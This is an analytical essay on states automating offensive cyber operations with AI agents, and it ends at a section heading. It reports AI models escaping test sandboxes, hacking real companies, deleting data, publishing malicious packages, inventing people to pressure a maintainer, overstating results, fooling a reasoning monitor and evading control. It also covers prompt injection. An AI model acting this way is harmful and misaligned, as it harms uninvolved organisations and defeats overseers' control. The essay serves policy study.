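# Should states use AI to automate offensive cyber operations?

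## What is being automated, and which states are doing it

An offensive cyber operation is the entry into or disruption of another party's computer systems without permission, to spy, cause harm or prepare for either. States have run such operations for decades, first through intelligence agencies and later also through dedicated military commands. The United States established its Cyber Command in 2010, and the United Kingdom announced its National Cyber Force in 2020. Software does much of the routine work in these organisations, but people have usually decided what to do next.

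AI agents could take over some of those choices. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. An agent that can run programs can run hacking programs, read their output and try something else when an attempt fails. Whether a state should allow this depends a good deal on which part of the operation the agent handles and whether a person still approves its actions.

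### The steps of an operation

Suppose a state at war wants to stop the computers that schedule an enemy army's fuel deliveries. The table follows that operation through seven steps. "Access" means getting into a system and staying there, and the "effect" is what the operation does to the target, such as deleting data or stopping a machine. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The last column gives only the usual division of labour, because procedures differ between countries and governments keep the details secret.

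| Step | What happens | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Planners settle on the fuel-scheduling system | Commanders or ministers, on advice from intelligence officers and lawyers |
| Reconnaissance | Analysts map the network's machines, software, suppliers and staff | Analysts, with programs that do most of the collecting |
| Finding a flaw | Specialists look for a way in, such as an outdated program, a careless employee or a zero-day | Specialists, and often someone senior if the flaw is a zero-day |
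| Access | Operators use the flaw to get in, and install software that keeps them in | Operators, under an agreed plan |
| Moving through the network | Operators work their way from the first machine to the ones that hold the schedules | Operators at the keyboard, minute by minute |
| Effect | Operators delete the schedules or stop the servers | A commander, who gives the order |
| Withdrawal | Operators remove their tools and traces, or leave a hidden way back in | Operators, under the same plan |

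Operators have to study each new machine they reach and look for flaws in it, so they may repeat the middle steps in the table dozens of times. A spying operation may have no effect beyond copying files. In other cases a state gets in and waits, sometimes for years, so that it can act later if it wants to.

The decisions also differ a lot in size. Senior people make a few large ones per operation, such as choosing the target, the effect, and perhaps whether to use a zero-day, since a defender who spots one in use can have it fixed everywhere. Analysts and operators make the rest, which are small, technical and often quick. These are the natural candidates for automation, and US officials describe their plans in roughly these terms. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, told a House committee in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026) that AI would let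 the military automate cyber work in "lower risk areas" and move its people to more specialised tasks. She did not define lower risk, and the size of a decision is a poor guide to its risk, since an operator who moves to the wrong server can break something that nobody meant to touch.

### From advice to acting alone

AI can advise an operator. For example, a model ranks the likely flaws in the fuel network, and the operator picks one and does the rest. An agent can also act with a human in the loop, which means a person must approve a given action before the agent takes it. The agent might propose to log in to a server with a stolen password, then wait for approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Finally, an agent can act alone, with nobody watching or nobody able to step in. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sorts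 weapons along similar lines, but it excludes cyber capabilities.

These labels fit a single step better than a whole operation. If a commander chooses the target and orders the effect but an agent makes every choice in between, officials could fairly call the operation either human-controlled or autonomous, depending on which steps they had in mind. People can also only watch an agent that reports back. On an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, an agent cannot ask for approval and nobody can call it off, so people can control it only before launch.

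Malware could act without an operator before AI agents existed. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that security researchers discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap, spread between machines and triggered its effect with no operator in contact. But its developers had written its rules in advance, including a check for the exact industrial equipment they were targeting. An agent built on a language model works out its route during the operation, which lets it cope with a network that nobody has mapped but also makes it hard for its owners to list beforehand what it might do.

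### The United States

Much more is publicly known about American programmes than about any other country's, largely because the US military has to justify its budget to Congress. This does not mean that the United States is ahead.

Cyber Command, which directs the US military's cyber operations, requested $5 million for a programme called AI for Cyber Operations in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*. It expects to need $124 million in fiscal 2028 and about $50 million a year after that, which suggests that the early money is for building something rather than running it. Even the peak is small beside the nearly $4 billion that the command controls. For offence, the money would fund AI that helps develop targets, automated planning and analysis of what a mission depends on, to shorten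 the time between picking a target and acting on it. Nearly all of this work comes early in an operation, and most of it seems to be advisory. The request also covers "agentic AI frameworks", but lists them under a general heading, so it is unclear whether those agents would attack, defend or sort data.

The command's head, General Joshua Rudd, claimed a wider use in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), which he gave to a Senate committee in April. He said the command uses AI in collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control, and that many pilot projects already affect operations. Exploitation and manoeuvre roughly mean gaining access to a network and moving through it. Rudd did not say whether the AI in these projects advises people or acts. The answer may differ between projects, since a command official said in Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to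 veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026) that everyone there was doing their own "home brew" thing.

One motive is a shortage of people. Sutton said in September that commanders now ask for far more cyber operations than the force can supply (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026). Political direction also favours automation. On 6 March 2026 the White House published a seven-page cyber strategy with six priorities, including shaping adversaries' behaviour and promoting AI (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race*, 2026). The administration promised to disable threats "proactively" and told federal agencies to adopt AI-powered tools to protect their own networks (*Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy*, 2026). It also meant to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks (Washington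 Technology, *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats*, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how new this is. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the preference for striking before an adversary can act a major departure from earlier strategies. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* is more sceptical, noting that the Pentagon had already embraced "defend forward", the practice of confronting hackers near the source of their operations, in 2023. Defense One also reported that in August 2026 the administration acted on the private-sector part, moving to let vetted companies run government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups. The people who deploy offensive agents for the United States may therefore not all work for the government.

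The Pentagon was due to give a more detailed account of AI's role in a cyber strategy, which Sutton had promised would set out a "clear and specific vision" for AI across the cyber force. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, she also told senators that the strategy would ensure the military had the offensive capabilities it needed. The Record reported that she expected to finish it in the summer, and Defense One's sources later expected a release around 8 September. There is no public sign that it came out. Otto's account of Sutton's speech two weeks after that date mentions no published strategy, and no news report of a release had surfaced by early December. An unpublicised or classified version could exist.

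The Army has been more forthcoming about agents that already work. In an interview and speech in August 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that a small team called Task Force Lexington had been building them since April (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*). Each agent gets a human job description, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. Some play the attacker in exercises against the Army's own defences, and 17 teams search the Pentagon's network for intruders every day. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents first train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and move to the Army's live network over time.

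Eubank said in August that humans carry all the risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In October he added that all work had a human in the loop, and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. The arrangements Ceder describes fit the term "human in the loop" only loosely. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and teams of agents check in with a human team daily. A daily check-in adds little if people approve each action in advance, and if they do not, the arrangement is closer to a human on the loop. Eubank also told his October audience that the command means to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents learn, so his assurances should not be read as permanent. The Army's cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh,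 also left room for more autonomy in Project Griffin, a separate effort to build defensive agents. He told AFCEA that they would respond to intrusions together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously".

The Army wants AI for attack to be considerably more independent. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to possible contractors for a programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, which focuses mainly on offensive missions. The agents would find their own way through computer networks and "neutralize" targets, which could mean permanently or temporarily disabling a threat, or deleting it. *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises further details from the Intercept article. The software would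 spread from device to device like a worm, on air-gapped systems as well as in the cloud, send little back to the Army, disguise what it did send, and remove itself at the end. The Army could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but it also asks for "Self-Directed Behavior" in the documents.

Much of this is public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found the demand for "minimal human oversight" on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with the command's technology centre. Slides on the same site describe an example where the software reaches a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The claim that offence comes first, however, rests on a leaked document that Biddle obtained and Stanciuc had not seen. If the plan works as written, people would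 choose the target and perhaps get the software onto a first machine. The agent would then explore the network, move through it, produce the intended effect and withdraw by itself.

So far ECHOTRIBBLE is evidence of what the Army wants. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five companies gave presentations, and on 8 October the organisers picked one proposal, whose author they have not named. The slides scheduled a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But on 20 October the contract had not yet been awarded, so a prototype before spring 2027 looks unlikely. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, also found it unclear whether the Army had got a working tool from the project.

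This is also why Eubank's statement and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents can both be accurate, since he was talking about the agents he has now. They will be harder to reconcile later, because nobody can approve the individual actions of an agent on an air-gapped enemy network. The Army will have to relax either its human-in-the-loop practice or its specification. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

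### The United Kingdom

Britain's National Cyber Force draws its staff from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the government's defence laboratory. It has £5 billion committed to it through 2030 and says it runs operations every day (Martin, 2026, *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*). In 2023 the force published its doctrine, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, under which operations should be accountable, meaning they follow the law and answer to ministers and overseers; precise in their timing and choice of target; and calibrated, meaning planners assess the impact beforehand and keep it in proportion. The force presented this as a contrast with how Britain's adversaries behave.

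The last two adjectives depend on somebody being able to predict what a tool will do in the target's network. An agent that chooses its own route is harder to predict, though careful limits on where it may go would help. The force rarely discusses its work, on the grounds that disclosure would spoil the effect of covert operations, so it is difficult to tell from outside how it sees the matter. None of the four officials whom Martin quoted at the opening of its headquarters in November 2026 mentioned AI, although GCHQ's director did refer to rapidly changing technology. Because the force says so little about its work in general, I would not take this as evidence that it is holding back on AI.

 

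### China

Chinese military writers expect war to pass from an "informatised" stage, built on networks and data, to an "intelligentised" one, in which AI shapes planning, command and combat. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and at the 2022 Party Congress Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, describes Chinese strategists who foresee a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. These sources describe doctrine and aspirations, mostly about warfare in general, and do not establish that the Chinese military has agents that can carry out a cyber attack.

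Outsiders know about states' capabilities mainly from operations that have been detected. Sutton pointed to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two state-sponsored groups that have used known flaws and zero-days to get into American infrastructure and have proved hard to remove. She did not attribute their success to AI. She predicted that China "will leverage AI" to scale up such operations, but she was making the case for her own department's programmes. The evidence that Chinese operators use commercial models is firmer, and includes the espionage campaign in which they used Anthropic's Claude. Sutton also cited industry reports of hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea using AI. She cited a Google finding from February 2026 that attackers use its Gemini model at every stage of an operation, though a person could still be making each decision.

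### The research behind the programmes

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems found flaws in software, repaired their own copies and exploited their rivals' copies without human help. Its later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, rewarded defence. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. A NATO research group designed agents that would run on military systems, hide from enemy malware and fight intruders when no human was within reach. Attack and defence share most of this work. To prove that a flaw is real, a system produces an input that triggers it. A defender then writes a repair, and an attacker develops the same input into a way to break in. The NATO design also overlaps with ECHOTRIBBLE, since an agent that can hide, act without orders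 and delete hostile software on a friendly network has much of what it would need to operate on someone else's.

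## What AI agents can do, and what a state gains

Supporters of automation point first to a shortage of skilled hackers. It takes years to train someone to work through an unfamiliar military network without setting off alarms, and that person can attend to only a few networks at once. If agents made the small decisions, the same person could supervise many operations. Speed also matters, because a defender may fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, and a general who wants the enemy's fuel schedules erased probably needs it done before a particular battle.

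Russia's war in Ukraine suggests what happens when a state runs short of access to enemy networks. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion. The hackers had used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods, according to the summary of his work in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Access can take months to prepare, and a destructive attack usually reveals it to defenders, so a state at war can use up its access faster than its specialists can replace it. AI agents that found new ways in within days would ease the shortage. They might not have made the Russian campaign succeed, because Ukraine's defenders were also improving, with a lot of help from Western companies.

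The Just Security article discusses future agents that could run campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months. A state could run many copies of such an agent in parallel against a whole sector, such as an enemy's energy companies. A small model left on a compromised machine could also help spies by reading the files there and sending back only the valuable ones, which is less conspicuous than copying everything.

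A state may also fear that a rival will automate first. This is a good reason to spend money on defence but a weaker reason to automate attack, since an offensive agent does not stop an incoming one unless the state uses it to disrupt the attackers' own systems. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the safeguards in commercial models cannot restrain an adversary who runs its own model, so defenders have to develop offensive skills themselves. That supports building offensive agents and testing them on a state's own networks, but whether to use them on other networks is a separate decision.

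### How state hackers already use AI

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as staff of legitimate security firms. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value.

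People picked the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. Supporters of automation have roughly this arrangement in mind, with humans making only the large decisions. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could oversee at least six intrusions at once if approvals were the whole job.

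Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic does not estimate how much skilled time that took. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Nobody knows how many a human team would have managed against the same thirty targets, so it is hard to say whether this is a poor result. An intelligence agency may be content with a low success rate if failed attempts use few resources and nobody traces them.

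Several security researchers doubted the account. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders look for the same intruder. The report also names no victims, so outsiders could not check it. Other critics pointed out that the hackers had mostly used ordinary open-source tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that would benefit it. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders, and in the report it advises security teams to try using AI.

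The missing evidence casts serious doubt on the precise figures. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not define a unit of tactical work. The commercial motive is a weaker objection, because Anthropic admits in the same report that its own product broke into government agencies and invented findings while doing so. Anthropic also reported that the attackers used ordinary tools, but drew the opposite conclusion, that they needed little technical innovation because Claude could coordinate tools that anyone can get. This is a reasonable reply if the argument is about labour, but it does not show that Claude could replace the people who find zero-days or write specialised malware.

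Evidence from 2026 makes the central claim easier to believe. DiMolfetta reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026) that, by July, researchers had found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions. Just Security notes that Google's threat analysts have found early malware that uses an AI model. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a program that runs hacking agents. Another Anthropic misuse report, published in September 2026, covers dozens of groups that the company tracks.

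Reports of this kind are inherently incomplete. An AI company can see what people ask its own models to do, but not what hackers do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The states with the most to hide have a strong reason to work that way, so companies probably learn most about the less careful ones.

### What the strongest models can do in a test

Tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know what they built and can watch everything the model does. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published results from tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ, responded the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

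Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). In earlier tests, the institute had planted a route for models to find. This time it planted none and added stronger security controls (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Each model had to compromise the network without human help. The table gives the results for the three OpenAI models the institute tested.

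| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April the institute had reported the first model to finish a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route. Eight months later, two models formed hypotheses about an unfamiliar network, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. The costs cover only the use of the model, but they are tiny compared with a skilled operator's salary.

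The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so members of the public would not get the same results, but a state might if it trained its own model, negotiated with a supplier or used an open-weight model. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, reasoning that they trail the leading models by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That date is uncertain. When the AI Security Institute measured the gap earlier in 2026, it cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

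Zero Energy was also easier than a defended network in ways that matter to a state. It had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, so the institute did not learn whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live system. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

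The NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But it thought it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards, and that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. A foreign military network is presumably harder to compromise than a company network that falls short of those standards.

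Another evaluation found the same weakness. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported that the model succeeded every time in tests of network attack and of finding and exploiting flaws. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, against 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Although GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, it was barely better at staying hidden, an ability a state needs if it wants to remain in a network for years.

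These results have quickly overtaken official forecasts. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to remain in the loop. Whether Zero Energy refutes this depends on whether an "advanced" attack has to get past an alert defender. The centre itself now says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Its current assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. In its 2026 annual review, the centre also predicts that China and Russia will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028, and thinks it highly likely that criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes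 the likely change as one of speed, scale and efficiency, and the centre does not expect AI to change what hostile states want.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

A state's gain also depends on how its targets use the same technology. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use agents more freely than defenders can, as Martin (2026) summarises in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attempt to break in either works or fails, and automated tools handle such clear signals well, whereas defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a defensive agent works on the systems it is supposed to protect, and a bad firewall rule can shut down the business. On this argument, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

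This describes a criminal better than a careful state. If an agent trips an alarm, a state may lose access that took a year to prepare, or reveal a zero-day it wanted to keep. The agent may also damage the wrong system, which matters to a force that has promised precision, as Britain's has. Chismon suggests that defenders judge the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An officer deciding whether to approve an offensive agent could use the same list, and would often end up as cautious as the defender.

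The opposing case depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. A British government project that used AI to search live government systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). It adds that defenders will get this advantage only with investment and discipline.

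Chismon and the annual review disagree less than they seem to, since he is discussing the short term and defensive agents that are not yet reliable. The slow part of defence is installing the fixes. Horne's agency notes that even state-sponsored hackers often exploit flaws that already have patches. Automated flaw-finding could still hurt states that attack. Each zero-day that a software maker finds and fixes is one fewer that an intelligence agency can hold in reserve, so the agency may need automation just to maintain its stock.

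Counts of actual attacks are inconclusive. In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November they had seen none in exploitation either. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This is a narrower claim than a rise in all attacks, since some of the increase could come from existing attackers switching to AI tools. The NCSC found that the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but exploited only familiar weaknesses and were noisy enough to detect easily. It warned that later tools might be stealthier.

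A RUSI commentary suggests that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage could come from what people can still add, such as niche skills, operations against physical machinery, or the recruitment of an insider. Established cyber powers have the most people who can do this work. Automation might therefore help weaker states catch up at routine hacking while leaving the hardest operations to the states that can already do them.

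### Speed, intensity and control

Faster hacking may not bring a proportionate strategic gain. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations. Intensity here means the strength of an operation's effects, and control means the attacker's ability to decide what those effects are and where they stop. Attackers work inside systems that other people designed and can repair, and they have to stay hidden while they learn how those systems behave. If they hurry, they learn less and make more mistakes. A stronger effect takes longer to prepare and gives the victim more chances to notice.

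Maschmeyer drew his evidence from Russian operations against Ukraine before the full-scale invasion. Hackers spent months preparing to cut off electricity in 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, but it spread to companies around the world. Operations are of limited use to a commander if they take months and have little effect, or if they do serious damage that the attacker can't control.

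AI most clearly relaxes the limit on speed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours for a network that experts had spent months securing, and much of the preparation Maschmeyer describes is similar work. AI's influence on intensity is more mixed. Agents could produce a larger total effect by hitting many targets at once, but a strong effect on one power station still requires knowledge of its equipment, which a model may not be able to get at all.

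There is much less evidence that AI improves control. In the Claude campaign, people had to catch invented results. Evasion scores have hardly changed, and in the summer of 2026 models from four companies reached real systems during security tests. The tests that models now pass easily also measure little about control, because they use simulated networks that nobody depends on, so an agent can break things without consequence.

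A state could use the time it saves to gain more control over an operation. Agents might build a copy of the target network, rehearse the operation on it a hundred times and show planners where the effect would spread. The operation would then take about as long as it does today, but be safer. But Cyber Command is buying AI partly for speed, and a commander who fears that a rival is moving faster will find it hard to use the saved weeks for rehearsal.

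## How an automated operation can escape control or widen a conflict

Faster operations bring risks of their own. The software may hit the wrong system, or its owner may lose control of it. Other people may get hold of it, or a rival may misread what it is doing and escalate.

### Hitting the wrong system

Stuxnet and NotPetya, which both predate AI agents, differed in whether their code limited the damage. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, but damaged only the Iranian enrichment plant because it checked for specific equipment. Its developers also programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, had no comparable check. In June 2017 its operators distributed it through an update to an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses. It wrecked whatever machines it could reach,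 including those of the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and some Russian firms. A White House assessment put the losses at more than $10 billion.

So software can spread widely and still do limited damage if its developers know the target in great detail and care about avoiding harm to others. But neither program chose its own route, so these cases don't show how often an AI agent will choose wrongly.

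Better evidence comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had left a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, and the company later found a fourth. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Their instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

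In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company unconnected to the exercise, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

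Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, whose belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. In September it changed its mind, and it now blames biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

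A military might reduce the risk of such attacks by giving its agents a list of permitted targets and not telling them that the world is a simulation. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a replication, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, against 80 percent for Mythos 5. Human operators also hit the wrong machines, and governments don't publish how often. But a target list would not necessarily have prevented the Opus 4.7 error. The model knew that the company was real and took it for the target because the names matched. An agent could make the same mistake on a foreign network where an army's servers are next to a hospital's.

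The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

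Even a low error rate adds up over a large operation. Suppose an agent touches n systems, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a wrongful effect. The chance of at least one wrongful effect is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10 percent for 100 systems and 63 percent for 1,000. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the tests can't supply a real figure. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, a far lower rate than AISI's, but most of the runs it reviewed may never have had a working internet connection.

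Real errors would not be independent, because copies of a model share its blind spots and often its instructions. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by the same partner. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in a single line of activity. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the extreme case, all 1,000 systems fail together or none does. The chance of any wrongful effect is then 0.1 percent, but an accident hits all 1,000. The average damage is the same as with independent errors, but a state could run hundreds of operations without an accident and wrongly conclude that its agent was safe.

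### Losing control of the agent

An agent that hits the wrong system may still stop when its owner tells it to, but operators could also lose control of it. In March 2026 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, considered this risk in agents that could run a whole campaign, which they call "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". In Just Security they describe three ways it could happen. A design flaw could make an agent drift from its objectives, an adversary could subvert it, or several agents could interact in ways nobody had anticipated.

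The researchers think that early agents of this kind are unlikely to become a lasting threat. An agent outside its owner's control would need a continuing supply of computing power, and would have to withstand attempts by its owner and everyone else to stop it. Most would probably fail at one or the other. But states would pay for agents that can survive the defenders of a hostile network, and much the same qualities may let an agent resist its owner's attempts to stop it.

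The Institute estimates that such agents might be feasible once AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 192 hours. In late 2025 the best models managed software tasks of about six and a half hours, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Reaching 192 hours would take almost five more doublings, which points to late 2028. For cyber tasks, the same calculation starts from 80 minutes in mid-2025, assumes a doubling every eight months and arrives at 2030. The researchers call this a rough sketch. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for steps that an attacker can try only once. The Zero Energy results suggest that agents may be able to move through networks before 2030, but they do not show whether agents could stay hidden for months.

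Some AI safety researchers object to such agents altogether. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal whose organisation Evitable campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that autonomous systems with a mandate to "neutralize threats" would be "incredibly dangerous". He was responding to the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE plan, and argued that AI systems had already "knowingly" attacked unintended targets. "Knowingly" slightly overstates the evidence. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

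Krueger's objection still applies without the word, because an agent that wrongly concludes a target is permitted does the same damage as one that knows the target is off limits. It may also be harder to catch. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning that the systems were simulated.

A more ordinary danger is that an enemy subverts the agent. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls prompt injection the foremost unsolved problem in the security of advanced models. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model may follow them because it cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The paper cites an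 experiment by Nasr and colleagues (2025) that bypassed 12 published defences with success rates above 90 percent. An offensive agent has to read files on a network that its enemy controls, so the enemy has many chances to plant such instructions.

Engineers can respond by putting limits outside the model, in ordinary software that enforces them regardless of the model's output. The Army already asks for such limits on defensive agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Project Griffin's agents must have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, an undo function and a complete record of what they did. Administrators must also be able to set the level of confidence the system needs before it responds.

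These controls depend on the Army owning the network. On an enemy's air-gapped system, only cruder limits would work, such as an expiry date or a fixed list of equipment, both of which Stuxnet had. A tighter list reduces what the state gains from the agent's ability to adapt. If the state used a remote shutdown signal, an enemy who learned how to send it could switch the agent off too.

### Attack tools in other people's hands

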